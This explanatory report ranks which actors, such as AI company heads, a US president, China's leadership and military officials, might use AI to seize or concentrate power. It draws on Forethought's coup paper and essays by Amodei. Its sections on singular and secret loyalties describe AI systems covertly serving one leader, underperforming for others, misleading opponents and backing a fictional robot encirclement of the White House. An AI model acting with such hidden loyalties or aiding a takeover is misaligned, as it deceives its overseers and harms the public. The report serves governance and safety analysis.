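# Which actors are most likely to use AI to concentrate power

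## What counts as using AI to seize or concentrate power

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group of people using AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check. It is a young subject within AI governance, which concerns how governments, companies and the public should direct the technology. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's overview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counted only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk. Most of them start from the idea that AI could free a leader from depending on other people. They disagree about whether to worry about the head of an AI company, a president, a general or a ruling party.

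### Why rulers have needed other people

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) builds on that definition and lists the people whose help the powerful have so far needed. A head of state has depended on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on him. A company head has needed the support of a board and senior executives. Ordinary people have had less influence over the powerful, but still some, because someone had to do the work, serve in the army and cooperate with the administration.

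Large undertakings need many people, and if enough of them refuse an order, it fails. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run.

Even coups carried out by a few soldiers depend on the rest of the army. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Hadshar, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains that a coup is a coordination game. Each unit of the army acts on what it expects the other units to do, so plotters can win by persuading everyone that they have already won. The ten soldiers in Ghana still needed the rest of the army to stay in its barracks and then to obey them the next morning. Coups succeeded more than 200 times worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but almost never in a mature democracy, where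 soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the AI research organisation Forethought, examines what happens when a leader no longer needs other people's cooperation to take power. It considers AI that surpasses the top human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. The paper estimates that if such a system needed no more computation than a human brain, an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. A leader with that workforce would not need to win anyone's support. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a memo or ignore it, but software would do such things only if somebody built it to.

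Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies (those that train models at or near the highest capability available). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he makes the same point about drones, arguing that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to object to. The Decoder reported that his main worry about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

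Civilians would also lose leverage, because a government that runs on AI labour can ignore a strike. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described labour as something valuable that nobody can confiscate from people, and that they can threaten to withhold by striking.

All of this depends on two conditions. First, AI must be able to replace people in enough of the jobs that matter. It need not replace all of them, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power. Hadshar said in the same interview that if AI stopped improving at its early 2026 level, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the range already seen in history. Second, access to AI must be unequal. If legislators, journalists, courts and rival companies had AI as capable as the would-be ruler's, it would strengthen their ability to check that ruler too, and it is far from clear who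 would gain the advantage.

### Where the border runs

Definitions of the problem vary widely in strictness. Hadshar's is very strict, requiring that a handful of people make all of the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs require that AI enable a small group to acquire power, that the group use it to disempower a majority of people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion) with 272 participants, uses a looser category that combines power centralisation with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and so includes much ordinary inequality.

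For comparing actors, a middle position based on whether anyone can still say no to them is more useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports this position, arguing that concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe and that the consequences depend on accountability, institutional constraints and whether people can contest decisions.

Some concentrations of power are lawful, so this report also needs a narrower term. Illegitimate dominance is control over one or more states that someone gains or keeps outside the law and without real consent. A coup is a clear example. Three less clear cases show where the two terms differ.

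The owners of a company that grows very rich by selling AI have wealth and influence, but they remain answerable so long as a legislature can tax the company, a regulator can break it up and customers can go to a rival. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion a year, or around 0.6% of world output. An AI company could legally earn far more, because the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour and some of that money would go to AI instead.

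Those remedies could stop working if a government came to depend on AI companies for its revenue. Hadshar compares this to states that depend on oil. On her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway among them is a healthy democracy. Norway's institutions were strong before the oil money came, which is a reason for optimism about other democracies. But Norway is also much less dependent on oil than the others, and Hadshar thinks governments may eventually draw nearly all their revenue from AI. Such a government would struggle to discipline the company that funded it. This would be power concentration, but whether it would also be illegitimate dominance depends on how strictly we read "real" in "real consent". Hadshar imagines, for example, elections that continue on schedule while parties choose their candidates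 with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that run those systems.

An elected president who automates the civil service under a valid statute is a harder case, because every step may be lawful. The statute lets the president automate but does not settle whose instructions the new systems follow. If they apply the law as it stands and can report an unlawful instruction, the country has a cheaper civil service and possibly a better one. If they put the president's directives first, he has removed thousands of people who could have refused him. Forethought sketches such a case, in which a popular president demands systems with only minimal checks for legality, officials resign in protest and the courts let the plan go ahead. Cheap AI labour would also let an administration use legal powers that it never had the staff to use, and use them mainly against its opponents. Automating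 an electoral commission matters more than automating a passport office, because the commission exists partly to restrain the president.

Here power concentration begins when the check disappears, and illegitimate dominance begins when the president takes advantage of its absence, for instance by cancelling an election. That second step would be a self-coup, or executive coup, in which someone already in office seizes power by removing the checks on that office. It follows what political scientists call backsliding, the gradual weakening of those checks from within the system. Hadshar concedes that the line between backsliding and a self-coup is "blurry and political". A president's opponents are likely to draw it earlier than his supporters do.

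When an autocrat who already rules without consent buys better surveillance, the result is entrenchment rather than seizure, meaning that AI makes a government that already holds power harder to remove. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. The saving in labour probably matters more, because a secret police with fewer officers has fewer people who might defect. The new system counts as AI-enabled power concentration if it frees the autocrat from a check that still worked on him, such as the fear of revolt or of a rival inside his own coalition. It changes rather little if he still depends just as much on the same police chief.

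Any ranking depends heavily on whether the definition includes keeping power as well as seizing it. According to Hadshar, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. If keeping power counts, the people most likely to use AI for this purpose are those already in office.

### One institution, one country, the world

Rankings of dangerous actors also tend to group together control of an institution, a country and the world, though these outcomes differ greatly in scale.

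Someone can gain control of an institution without a takeover. A chief executive, for example, already directs a company, and he could make his control almost complete, without breaking any law, by replacing its staff with AI systems that follow his instructions. Seizing control of a country, by contrast, requires the army's support, or at least its inaction, and a way to run the state afterwards.

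Capturing any one institution would not give someone control of the world. Hadshar points out that even the most powerful government doesn't make all the important decisions, so the path from one successful seizure to global control might be long. Forethought suggests the path could be much shorter if the seizure took place in the leading country. Very rapid AI progress might give that country extreme dominance over all others, and whoever had taken it over would inherit that dominance. Forethought names the United States as the country at the frontier and China as a possible successor.

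Hadshar also considers an economic route, in which one country or company outgrows everyone else until it holds nearly all the world's resources. She says the actor would have to start with more than half of world output. No country now produces more than a quarter. The actor would also have to give up gains from trade in the short term, stop its technology from spreading, and accept the precedent it was setting for its own factions.

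An actor can rank first for one outcome and near the bottom for another. Officers in a small state with a history of coups may have a fair chance of taking it over but almost no chance of gaining power beyond it. An American president faces much stronger resistance at home but would have far more power if he overcame it. The head of a leading AI company controls an institution more or less from the start, but would find it difficult to extend that control to a country.

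### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's authors identify three risk factors for AI-enabled coups. Each favours somewhat different people.

Singular loyalty means that an AI system openly obeys one leader or a small group over the law or the institution. Suppose that, during a crisis with a rival power, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they follow his orders as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots will then sometimes obey him even when his order is illegal. This mainly favours heads of state, and after them senior officers, because they have the standing to demand obedience publicly and can give a respectable reason for it. This is hard for designers to prevent, because a robot that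 refuses too readily is useless in war, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may disagree about what is legal.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but covertly serves another person or group. In Forethought's example, a chief executive replaces his staff with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until an army deploys a system that has inherited it. Secret loyalties mainly favour leaders of AI companies, because they control how the systems are developed, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign spy might also manage to instil one.

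Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals, but in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover. People disagree about whether detection will keep up. Auditors can test a model in thousands of situations and study its internal workings, and both methods are improving. But a company may not give auditors enough access, and if it has a long lead, the auditors' AI may be too weak to detect what the company's AI has concealed.

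Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI capabilities far beyond what everyone else has. In a hypothetical case, a government merges all frontier AI development into one agency for national security, and only the head of state can use its best systems for political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins by landslides. He prosecutes opponents selectively and stages a cyber attack that he blames on a foreign power. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone is left to stop him, and he has used no robot soldiers. Exclusive access is dangerous even if governments and armies never deploy the AI systems, whereas singular and secret loyalties become dangerous when they do.

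Exclusive access to advanced AI benefits whoever heads the leading project. That means company executives while companies run the projects, and senior officials if the state takes over. Exclusive access also makes it easier to bring about the other two factors, which are AI systems loyal to one leader and AI systems with hidden loyalties. A president could ask a private AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the army, and an executive could use superior research tools to hide a loyalty in an AI system where no outsider would find it.

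### The candidates

Forethought concludes that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, but it does not rank them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei does rank the actors who worry him.

Several kinds of actors could use AI to seize or concentrate power. Leaders of frontier AI companies direct the training of the most capable systems and can use them months before the public does. The US president commands the armed forces of the country where the leading companies are based. In China, the Communist Party directs the government, army and courts together, so its leaders have fewer independent bodies to overcome. Military and security services have weapons, and some of their officers are cleared to use the most dangerous cyber tools. A small coalition of officials and executives could combine the officials'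 legal authority with the executives' technical control. Wealthy individuals, political movements and other companies have money or followers but would need to obtain the AI. Existing autocrats need only keep the power they already have.

Hadshar has observed that, among researchers who worry mainly about deliberate seizures of power, some mostly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state. Other researchers worry less about anyone's plan than about economic forces that would empower a few people whether or not they sought power. She and Davidson differ along these lines, with Hadshar giving more weight to wealth and to the public's ability to understand what is going on.

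The two camps disagree partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a company could build a robot army quickly and in secret only if there were a large intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress that begins once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. A head of state could make the army's AI loyal to himself without such an explosion. He could buy the AI from several evenly matched companies, provided the country's institutions were already weakening and the companies did not jointly refuse him.

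## Comparing actors by means, motive and opportunity

Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. The same three terms help compare people who might use AI to seize power, provided each term is clearly defined.

Means are what an actor can do with AI. They include the systems it can direct, the compute (chips and data centres) it can run them on, and its ability to switch off their safeguards. Motive is whether the actor would want to seize power, for any reason, including a sincere fear that somebody worse is about to. Opportunity is whether circumstances would let it, which depends on whether courts, soldiers, rivals and staff could stop the attempt and whether a war or other emergency has distracted them. An army or a legal right to give orders counts as opportunity because it affects how much resistance the actor would meet.

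### Amodei's ranking

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei ranks dangerous actors by their access to AI, the political power they start with, and their history of repression. The ranking takes up only four paragraphs of the essay, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings.

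He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. He supports arming them with AI against autocracies, but fears that because these tools need so few people to operate them, they could bypass the safeguards that stop an army or intelligence service from turning on its own citizens. Non-democratic countries with large data centres come third. Most of them can't build frontier models, but their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI running there. AI companies come last, mainly because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

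The criteria match the three terms fairly well. Access to AI is a means, political power bears on opportunity, and a history of repression is some public evidence of motive. But the last criterion favours governments as the answer, because many have long records of repression. AI companies are too young to have such a record, and anyone planning a first seizure of power also lacks one. A record of repression is better evidence about who will hold on to power by force than about who will take it for the first time.

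Amodei lists these actors "in order of severity", and he writes near the start of the essay that he does not intend anything in it to convey likelihood. Severity combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so the order doesn't show which actors are most likely to seize power. If he thought that Chinese and American leaders were equally likely to seize power with AI, but that the Chinese case would do twice the harm, he would rank China first.

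He also runs one of the companies he ranks last, and admits that this is awkward. A company head has an interest in people worrying more about governments, and putting China first supports the chip export controls that Anthropic has lobbied for. These interests are a reason to check his ranking, but they don't show that it is wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave companies more weight. He noted that the East India Company had taken on some features of a state, and argued that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

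In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the companies' fourth place "curious". He thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. If AI systems stay under human control, he expects the advantage to go to whoever has capital and the most AI that will cooperate with them. By that test, an actor's past repression hardly matters and the companies rank higher.

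### A worked calculation

To rank actors by likelihood alone, we can split a successful seizure of power into three steps. A is the chance that an actor gains decisive access to AI, meaning control over systems good enough to make an attempt realistic. T is the chance that an actor with that access tries to seize power, and S is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of all three is A × T × S. A corresponds to means and T to motive. S covers most of opportunity, although circumstances can also change A and T.

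Success here means gaining unchecked power over the United States or over several countries. It excludes tighter control of China by its present leaders, whose S would otherwise be far higher.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Situation | Actor | A | T | S | A × T × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Company leader | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
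| Starting point | US president | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
| Starting point | China's leadership | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| US nationalises AI development | US president | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| US nationalises AI development | Company leader | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| One company far ahead | Company leader | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

Under the starting assumptions, the president is the most likely of the three to seize power using AI, with a chance of 0.9%. The company leader is twice as likely as the president to get decisive access to AI, but only a quarter as likely to use it to seize power. China's leadership is the most willing to do so, but ranks second because it is less likely to get the AI it needs or to succeed with it.

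Nationalisation changes only A, but it makes the president 24 times as likely as the company leader to seize power, even though neither has become more ambitious. The figure of 0.4 is based on the assumption that the government project has few checks. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought said that a carefully designed government project could reduce the risk of a coup below its present level, because so little now restrains either the companies or a president who makes demands of them. He would still prefer several regulated projects to a single one.

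If one company has a large lead, its leader ranks first, at 1.5%. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that several companies could stay close together until one of them automated AI research. That company might then speed up enough to be alone at the front, perhaps for a year. S rises as well as A here because, as Forethought points out, a company that far ahead could become the main supplier of AI for military systems and the only organisation with the expertise to vet them.

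The ranking depends heavily on T, for which the evidence is weakest. If the company leader's T at the starting point were 15% instead of 5%, he would tie with the president. Errors in the three factors also multiply. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 27, and the president's 0.9% could be anything from 0.03% to 24%.

Davidson has made similar estimates in interviews. He told 80,000 Hours that any figure would be made up, but that he wouldn't be confident putting the chance of a tiny group seizing the United States below 1%. Four months later, he told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup there was 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that control over it would be very concentrated. He was less sure that a company executive would do something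 as egregious as building in a secret loyalty, or that the plan would then work, and he gave each of these steps about 40%. Multiplying the two gives 16%, so the remaining steps would need a combined probability of about 60% for the total to be 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a coup could also come through a president.

Davidson's 40% for willingness is eight times the company leader's T in the table. Part of the gap may be because he was asking whether any key executive would ever take that step, while the table describes one person.

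### How many people could try

Suppose five people hold positions from which they could attempt a seizure, and each independently has a 5% chance of trying. The chance that none of them tries is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one tries is about 23%. With twenty such people, it would be 64%. The same arithmetic applies to five people who hold one office in turn.

Ranking types of actor requires counting the positions of each type as well as assessing the typical person who holds one. The United States has one president at a time but several frontier AI companies, and each company may have more than one person with enough access to use its AI to concentrate power.

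Amodei argues that the number of actors matters most for the risk of destruction, because even a weak actor can cause it with a weapon that is hard to defend against. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so counting actors is not enough. He looks instead to the strongest actors and those closest to AI, who have a serious chance of winning.

Actors who hold advanced AI also obstruct each other. A sole holder with a 5% chance of trying to concentrate power and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries poses a 2.5% risk. Five holders who are each as likely to try, but have only a 10% chance of succeeding, pose almost the same combined risk. Spreading access among five companies is therefore safer only if it cuts each one's chance of success to less than a fifth of a sole holder's.

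Davidson thinks even two companies would bring much of the benefit. In his AXRP interview, he suggested that their systems could audit each other for secret loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot while the other company's AI could shut it down. If one system had a secret loyalty, that would be no reason to expect the other to share it.

The 23% also depends on the five people deciding independently. If the same law would deter them all, or the same crisis would tempt them all, they would tend to act or hold back together, and the chance that at least one tries would be closer to 5%.

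### Whether motive follows opportunity

Most company heads and politicians in mature democracies have probably never thought about staging a coup. This may support a T close to zero, but Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he finds it only partly reassuring. People rarely contemplate a coup that has no chance of succeeding, because thinking about it gains them nothing and could ruin them if anyone found out. If AI made success plausible, the same people would have something to gain by considering it.

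He thinks someone who already has a good deal of power is more likely to seek a little more, to achieve things they believe in, and keep increasing it than to set out to plot against the government. Many of the early steps would have a respectable explanation. A company might not report its AI's new capability for strategy because its disclosure agreements were ambiguous. It might write its AI's rules so that a small group had the final say, and call this a safety measure. Much later, the company's leader might become convinced that the government was doing terrible damage, and his AI adviser might offer him a nearly foolproof plan to replace it.

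Volkswagen installed software that made its cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute more on the road, which required many people to cooperate in something plainly illegal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson, guessed that they were drawn in step by step, because people would have objected to an outright proposal to cheat the test.

Coups are rare in mature democracies, which fits this account because it suggests that people try to seize power when they think they can get away with it. This doesn't prove the account, because officers in coup-prone countries may also have differed from American executives in what they thought acceptable.

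Wiblin put the success rate of past coups at about half of 400 attempts, but this figure also needs careful interpretation. Plotters choose when to act, so the recorded attempts are ones that somebody thought worth the risk. Estimates of S should likewise assume the circumstances in which an actor would try, which will usually be more favorable to the actor than average.

If motive does follow opportunity, a person's position matters more than his present intentions. T is the chance that he would try once he had decisive access, and his behaviour before then is weak evidence of it. Safeguards would also be more useful, because one that made success less likely would deter people from trying. If it halved both S and T, it would cut the risk to a quarter. Forethought similarly argues that leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

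Selection for high office may raise T as well. For biological weapons, Amodei thinks ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone skilled enough to release a plague probably has a promising career and a lot to lose. For seizures of power, the correlation could be positive, since people often reach the top of a company or a state partly because they want power and are good at getting it.

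The evidence for this is thin. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that company heads would quite likely want more power "on the margin", which is a much weaker motive than wanting a coup. They also have a lot to lose. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, said they seem to lead comfortable lives, and suggested that even a 5% chance that a secretly loyal AI had hidden goals of its own might put them off using it to take over. Davidson replied that a company already willing to release the AI would have accepted much of that risk, but he conceded that a coup plan might require spreading the AI faster than the company otherwise would.

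### When the factors rise together

The formula is correct only if each factor takes account of the ones before it. Estimating A, T and S separately and multiplying them can give a result that is much too low, because the same events often raise all three.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the leader's company gets far ahead of its rivals. If it does, he is more likely to have decisive access, more tempted to use it and more likely to succeed.

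| Situation | Chance | A | T | S | A × T × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company far ahead | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Company not far ahead | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.0007 |

Averaged over the two situations, A is 0.3, T is 0.05 and S is 0.2, the same as at the starting point, and multiplying those averages gives 0.003. But multiplying within each situation first and then combining the results gives about 0.0096, more than three times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely situation. The president's figure would have to be calculated the same way before anyone could compare the two.

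Forethought describes one way the factors reinforce each other. An AI system secretly loyal to one actor could do its best work for that actor, deliberately perform worse for everyone else, and give the actor's opponents misleading advice. The secret loyalty would then increase the actor's advantage in AI as well as their chance of success.

Actors also affect each other. Nationalisation takes access away from company leaders, but does not necessarily give it to the president. In a fictional scenario from the Forethought paper, the US government merges AI development into a single project in 2030 and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Like the chief executive in Forethought's other example, he replaces his researchers with obedient AI and later has it build secret loyalties into every new system. He does this because he fears Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. When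 the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

Reeves has access because of a government decision, and his motive is fear of what other officials will do with AI. A ranking limited to the familiar candidates, company leaders and presidents, would leave him out.

### Power that nobody set out to take

Power could become concentrated even if nobody tried to seize it. In that case, T would be zero for every actor, and so would every product in the table.

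David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote a paper on "gradual disempowerment". According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the paper's thesis is that humanity would inevitably lose its power if AI could do all human work. Before the Industrial Revolution, few people had much say in how their rulers governed them. Liberal democracies began to appear at about the same time as factories, and the two developments were probably connected.

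Mowshowitz expects something similar to happen by default, without any plotter, once states no longer need large numbers of people.

Amodei also worries that a small group could become rich enough to effectively control government policy, and that this has already begun. He recommends progressive taxation and a healthier relationship between the AI industry and government. Mowshowitz doubts that redistribution would be enough, because it would leave people with money but wouldn't make them necessary again.

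"Inevitably" is a strong word, because voters and legislatures could still interrupt the process. But if power did concentrate this way, the outcome would depend on who owned or directed the AI when other people's work stopped mattering, whatever those owners had intended. The company leader's 0.3% does not include this possibility.

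## Who controls access to AI: chips, data centres, models and deployment

An actor who wants to seize power with AI first needs access to it, and no company or government controls everything that access requires. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture most of these chips, which are largely designed by American companies such as Nvidia. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres, AI companies train models on them, and armies, government agencies and businesses use the models.

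Each layer of this supply chain gives the actor that controls it a different kind of power. We can compare the layers by whether that actor can deny AI to others, use it alone, change whom it serves, and see what other people do with it.

| Layer | Deny it to others | Use it alone | Change whom it serves | See what others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment and fabrication | Yes, but only future supply | No | No | Only who buys |
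| Chip design | Yes, but only future supply | Only with its own data centres | No | Mostly who buys |
| Data centres and cloud | Yes, almost at once | Only with a model to run | Only with the model's weights | How much computing power customers use |
| Trained models | Yes, unless the weights are public | Yes, with enough chips | Yes, by retraining | Yes, on its own servers |
| Deployment | Within its own organisation | Only if nobody else has the model | Partly, through instructions and permissions | Yes, among its own staff and users |

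### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced AI needs very large numbers of advanced chips, so whoever can withhold them can hold back a rival country. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI very likely falls within those years. If so, refusing to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to China could decide which country builds powerful AI first.

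Governments can deny chips to foreign buyers through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods or technology to foreigners. Under a 2018 law, the US Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The power to deny chips therefore lies more with governments than with chip companies, which would usually rather sell. The US government shares this power with others, because it needs Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's best chip-making machines out of China.

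The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Their share had been falling, and each of the biggest American cloud companies owned more than all the Chinese companies combined.

Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed fairly close. American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed them by only seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. A country with a twentieth of the chips would probably be further behind if chips were all that mattered.

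That comparison may understate what the controls achieve. It relies on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what one copy of a model can do. Replacing the staff of an army or a ministry would take huge numbers of copies, all of which need chips to run. The comparison also covers only released models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on a Chinese model of August 2026, argues that American companies often spend months testing a model before release, while Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs. The gap between the two sides' unreleased models is probably wider.

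Chip controls have a larger limitation for a ranking of people rather than countries. Even if the controls worked perfectly, they would only determine which countries had plenty of AI. They would not stop an American president or company head from misusing the AI they had helped keep in the United States.

A chip designer can also choose its customers, but it can't take back a chip it has sold, and it learns little about how the buyer uses the chip. A company gains more power from designing chips if it keeps them. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself.

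### Data centres and the companies that rent them out

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that train the best models often own very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI is 90% confident that each range contains the true figure.

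| Developer | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that the five together probably used less than half. If that is right, Anthropic used about 7% to 10%. A few months later, Anthropic announced one of the strongest models for hacking yet built, so a developer can reach the frontier without most of the world's chips. The developers' share probably grew during 2026, since OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to computing power for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

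OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, which gives the owners leverage over them. Anthropic would lose most of its ability to train models and serve customers if Google and Amazon switched off the machines they rent to it.

But the power to switch off a customer falls far short of control over its AI. A cloud company cannot run or retrain a customer's model without the weights, the numbers set during training, and copying them without permission would be theft. Developers also protect themselves by renting from several companies at once. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

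Google designs chips, owns more computing power than anyone else, trains frontier models and puts them into its own products, though it relies on other companies to manufacture the chips. This puts its management in a stronger position than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who need more outside companies to cooperate.

### Developers and their models

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it to serve someone else, or remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private can also cut off customers and see what they do on its servers. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. Developers are the only actors in the supply chain who can do all four things in the table, which is the main reason to think this layer matters most.

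AI companies can also use their models before anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, the use of an AI system only within the company that built it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their best systems for AI research, because skilled researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labour. As the leading company's advantage grew, it would have less reason to sell access to systems that were more valuable to it if kept private. Outsiders might not notice how much power the company was gaining. Stix and colleagues concede that there is little public information about internal use, and they want companies to tell selected government agencies what their private systems can do.

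In late 2026 the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it is now normal to hold a model back before releasing it. Interconnects calls it "very, very likely" that OpenAI and Anthropic privately have far better models than the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI, though nobody outside these companies can say how much better.

Others can take the developers' position away from them. A developer that rents chips depends on the company that owns them, and a developer with a frontier model usually has a rival whose model is nearly as capable.

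### The organisations that put AI to work

A model affects the world only through the things people connect it to, such as drones, tax records or a social media feed. An army chooses which system controls its robots and what that system may do without human approval. A government agency chooses which files a model can open, and a platform chooses what a model shows to its users. These organisations can also refuse to install a system, and an army's refusal would stop a company leader whose plan depended on secretly loyal military AI.

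Their right to refuse protects them less if their tests miss a secret loyalty, and a supplier that hosts the model can later withdraw or change it. An organisation can avoid the second problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer then receives no data and cannot alter or retire the model. But any loyalty the developer had trained into the model would still be there.

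For some uses of AI, the developer is also the deployer. AI companies already reach tens or hundreds of millions of people through their own products, which Amodei suggests they could use to "brainwash" users. They could do this without anyone else's permission, whereas they would need an army's agreement to put AI into weapons.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

The clearest case of exclusive access so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model in the previous few weeks to find thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and combined them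 so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

Project Glasswing gave the model to selected defenders so they could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access.

Anthropic chose these defenders. It could use the model itself without asking them, and it later trained Fable 5, a public version that blocks work useful for hacking. If its leaders had wanted power, they could have kept the flaws secret instead of reporting them. A few people with a way into every major operating system might have been able to read officials' messages or cut communications during a coup. Anthropic did publish digital fingerprints of many flaws it had not yet disclosed, so that outsiders could later confirm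 what it had known. This is a useful safeguard, but it can't prove that a company has listed every flaw it found.

Mythos's public lead over its nearest rival was short. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a company, and that it did slightly better than Mythos on separate expert-level tasks. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, but a large jump over past models gives little advantage if a competitor makes the same jump at nearly the same time.

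The 23 days exclude the time before the announcement, when Anthropic and some partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. For a while, then, the two companies may each have had capabilities that nobody else had, without the public knowing.

Flaws can also stay unpatched after a model stops being exclusive. By June, organisations had patched only 14% of the critical flaws Mythos had found, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*. Someone who had kept a private list of flaws in April could still have used most of it two months later. The same article reports that unauthorised users once got into Mythos, so people other than a company's leaders may also benefit from a model being kept exclusive.

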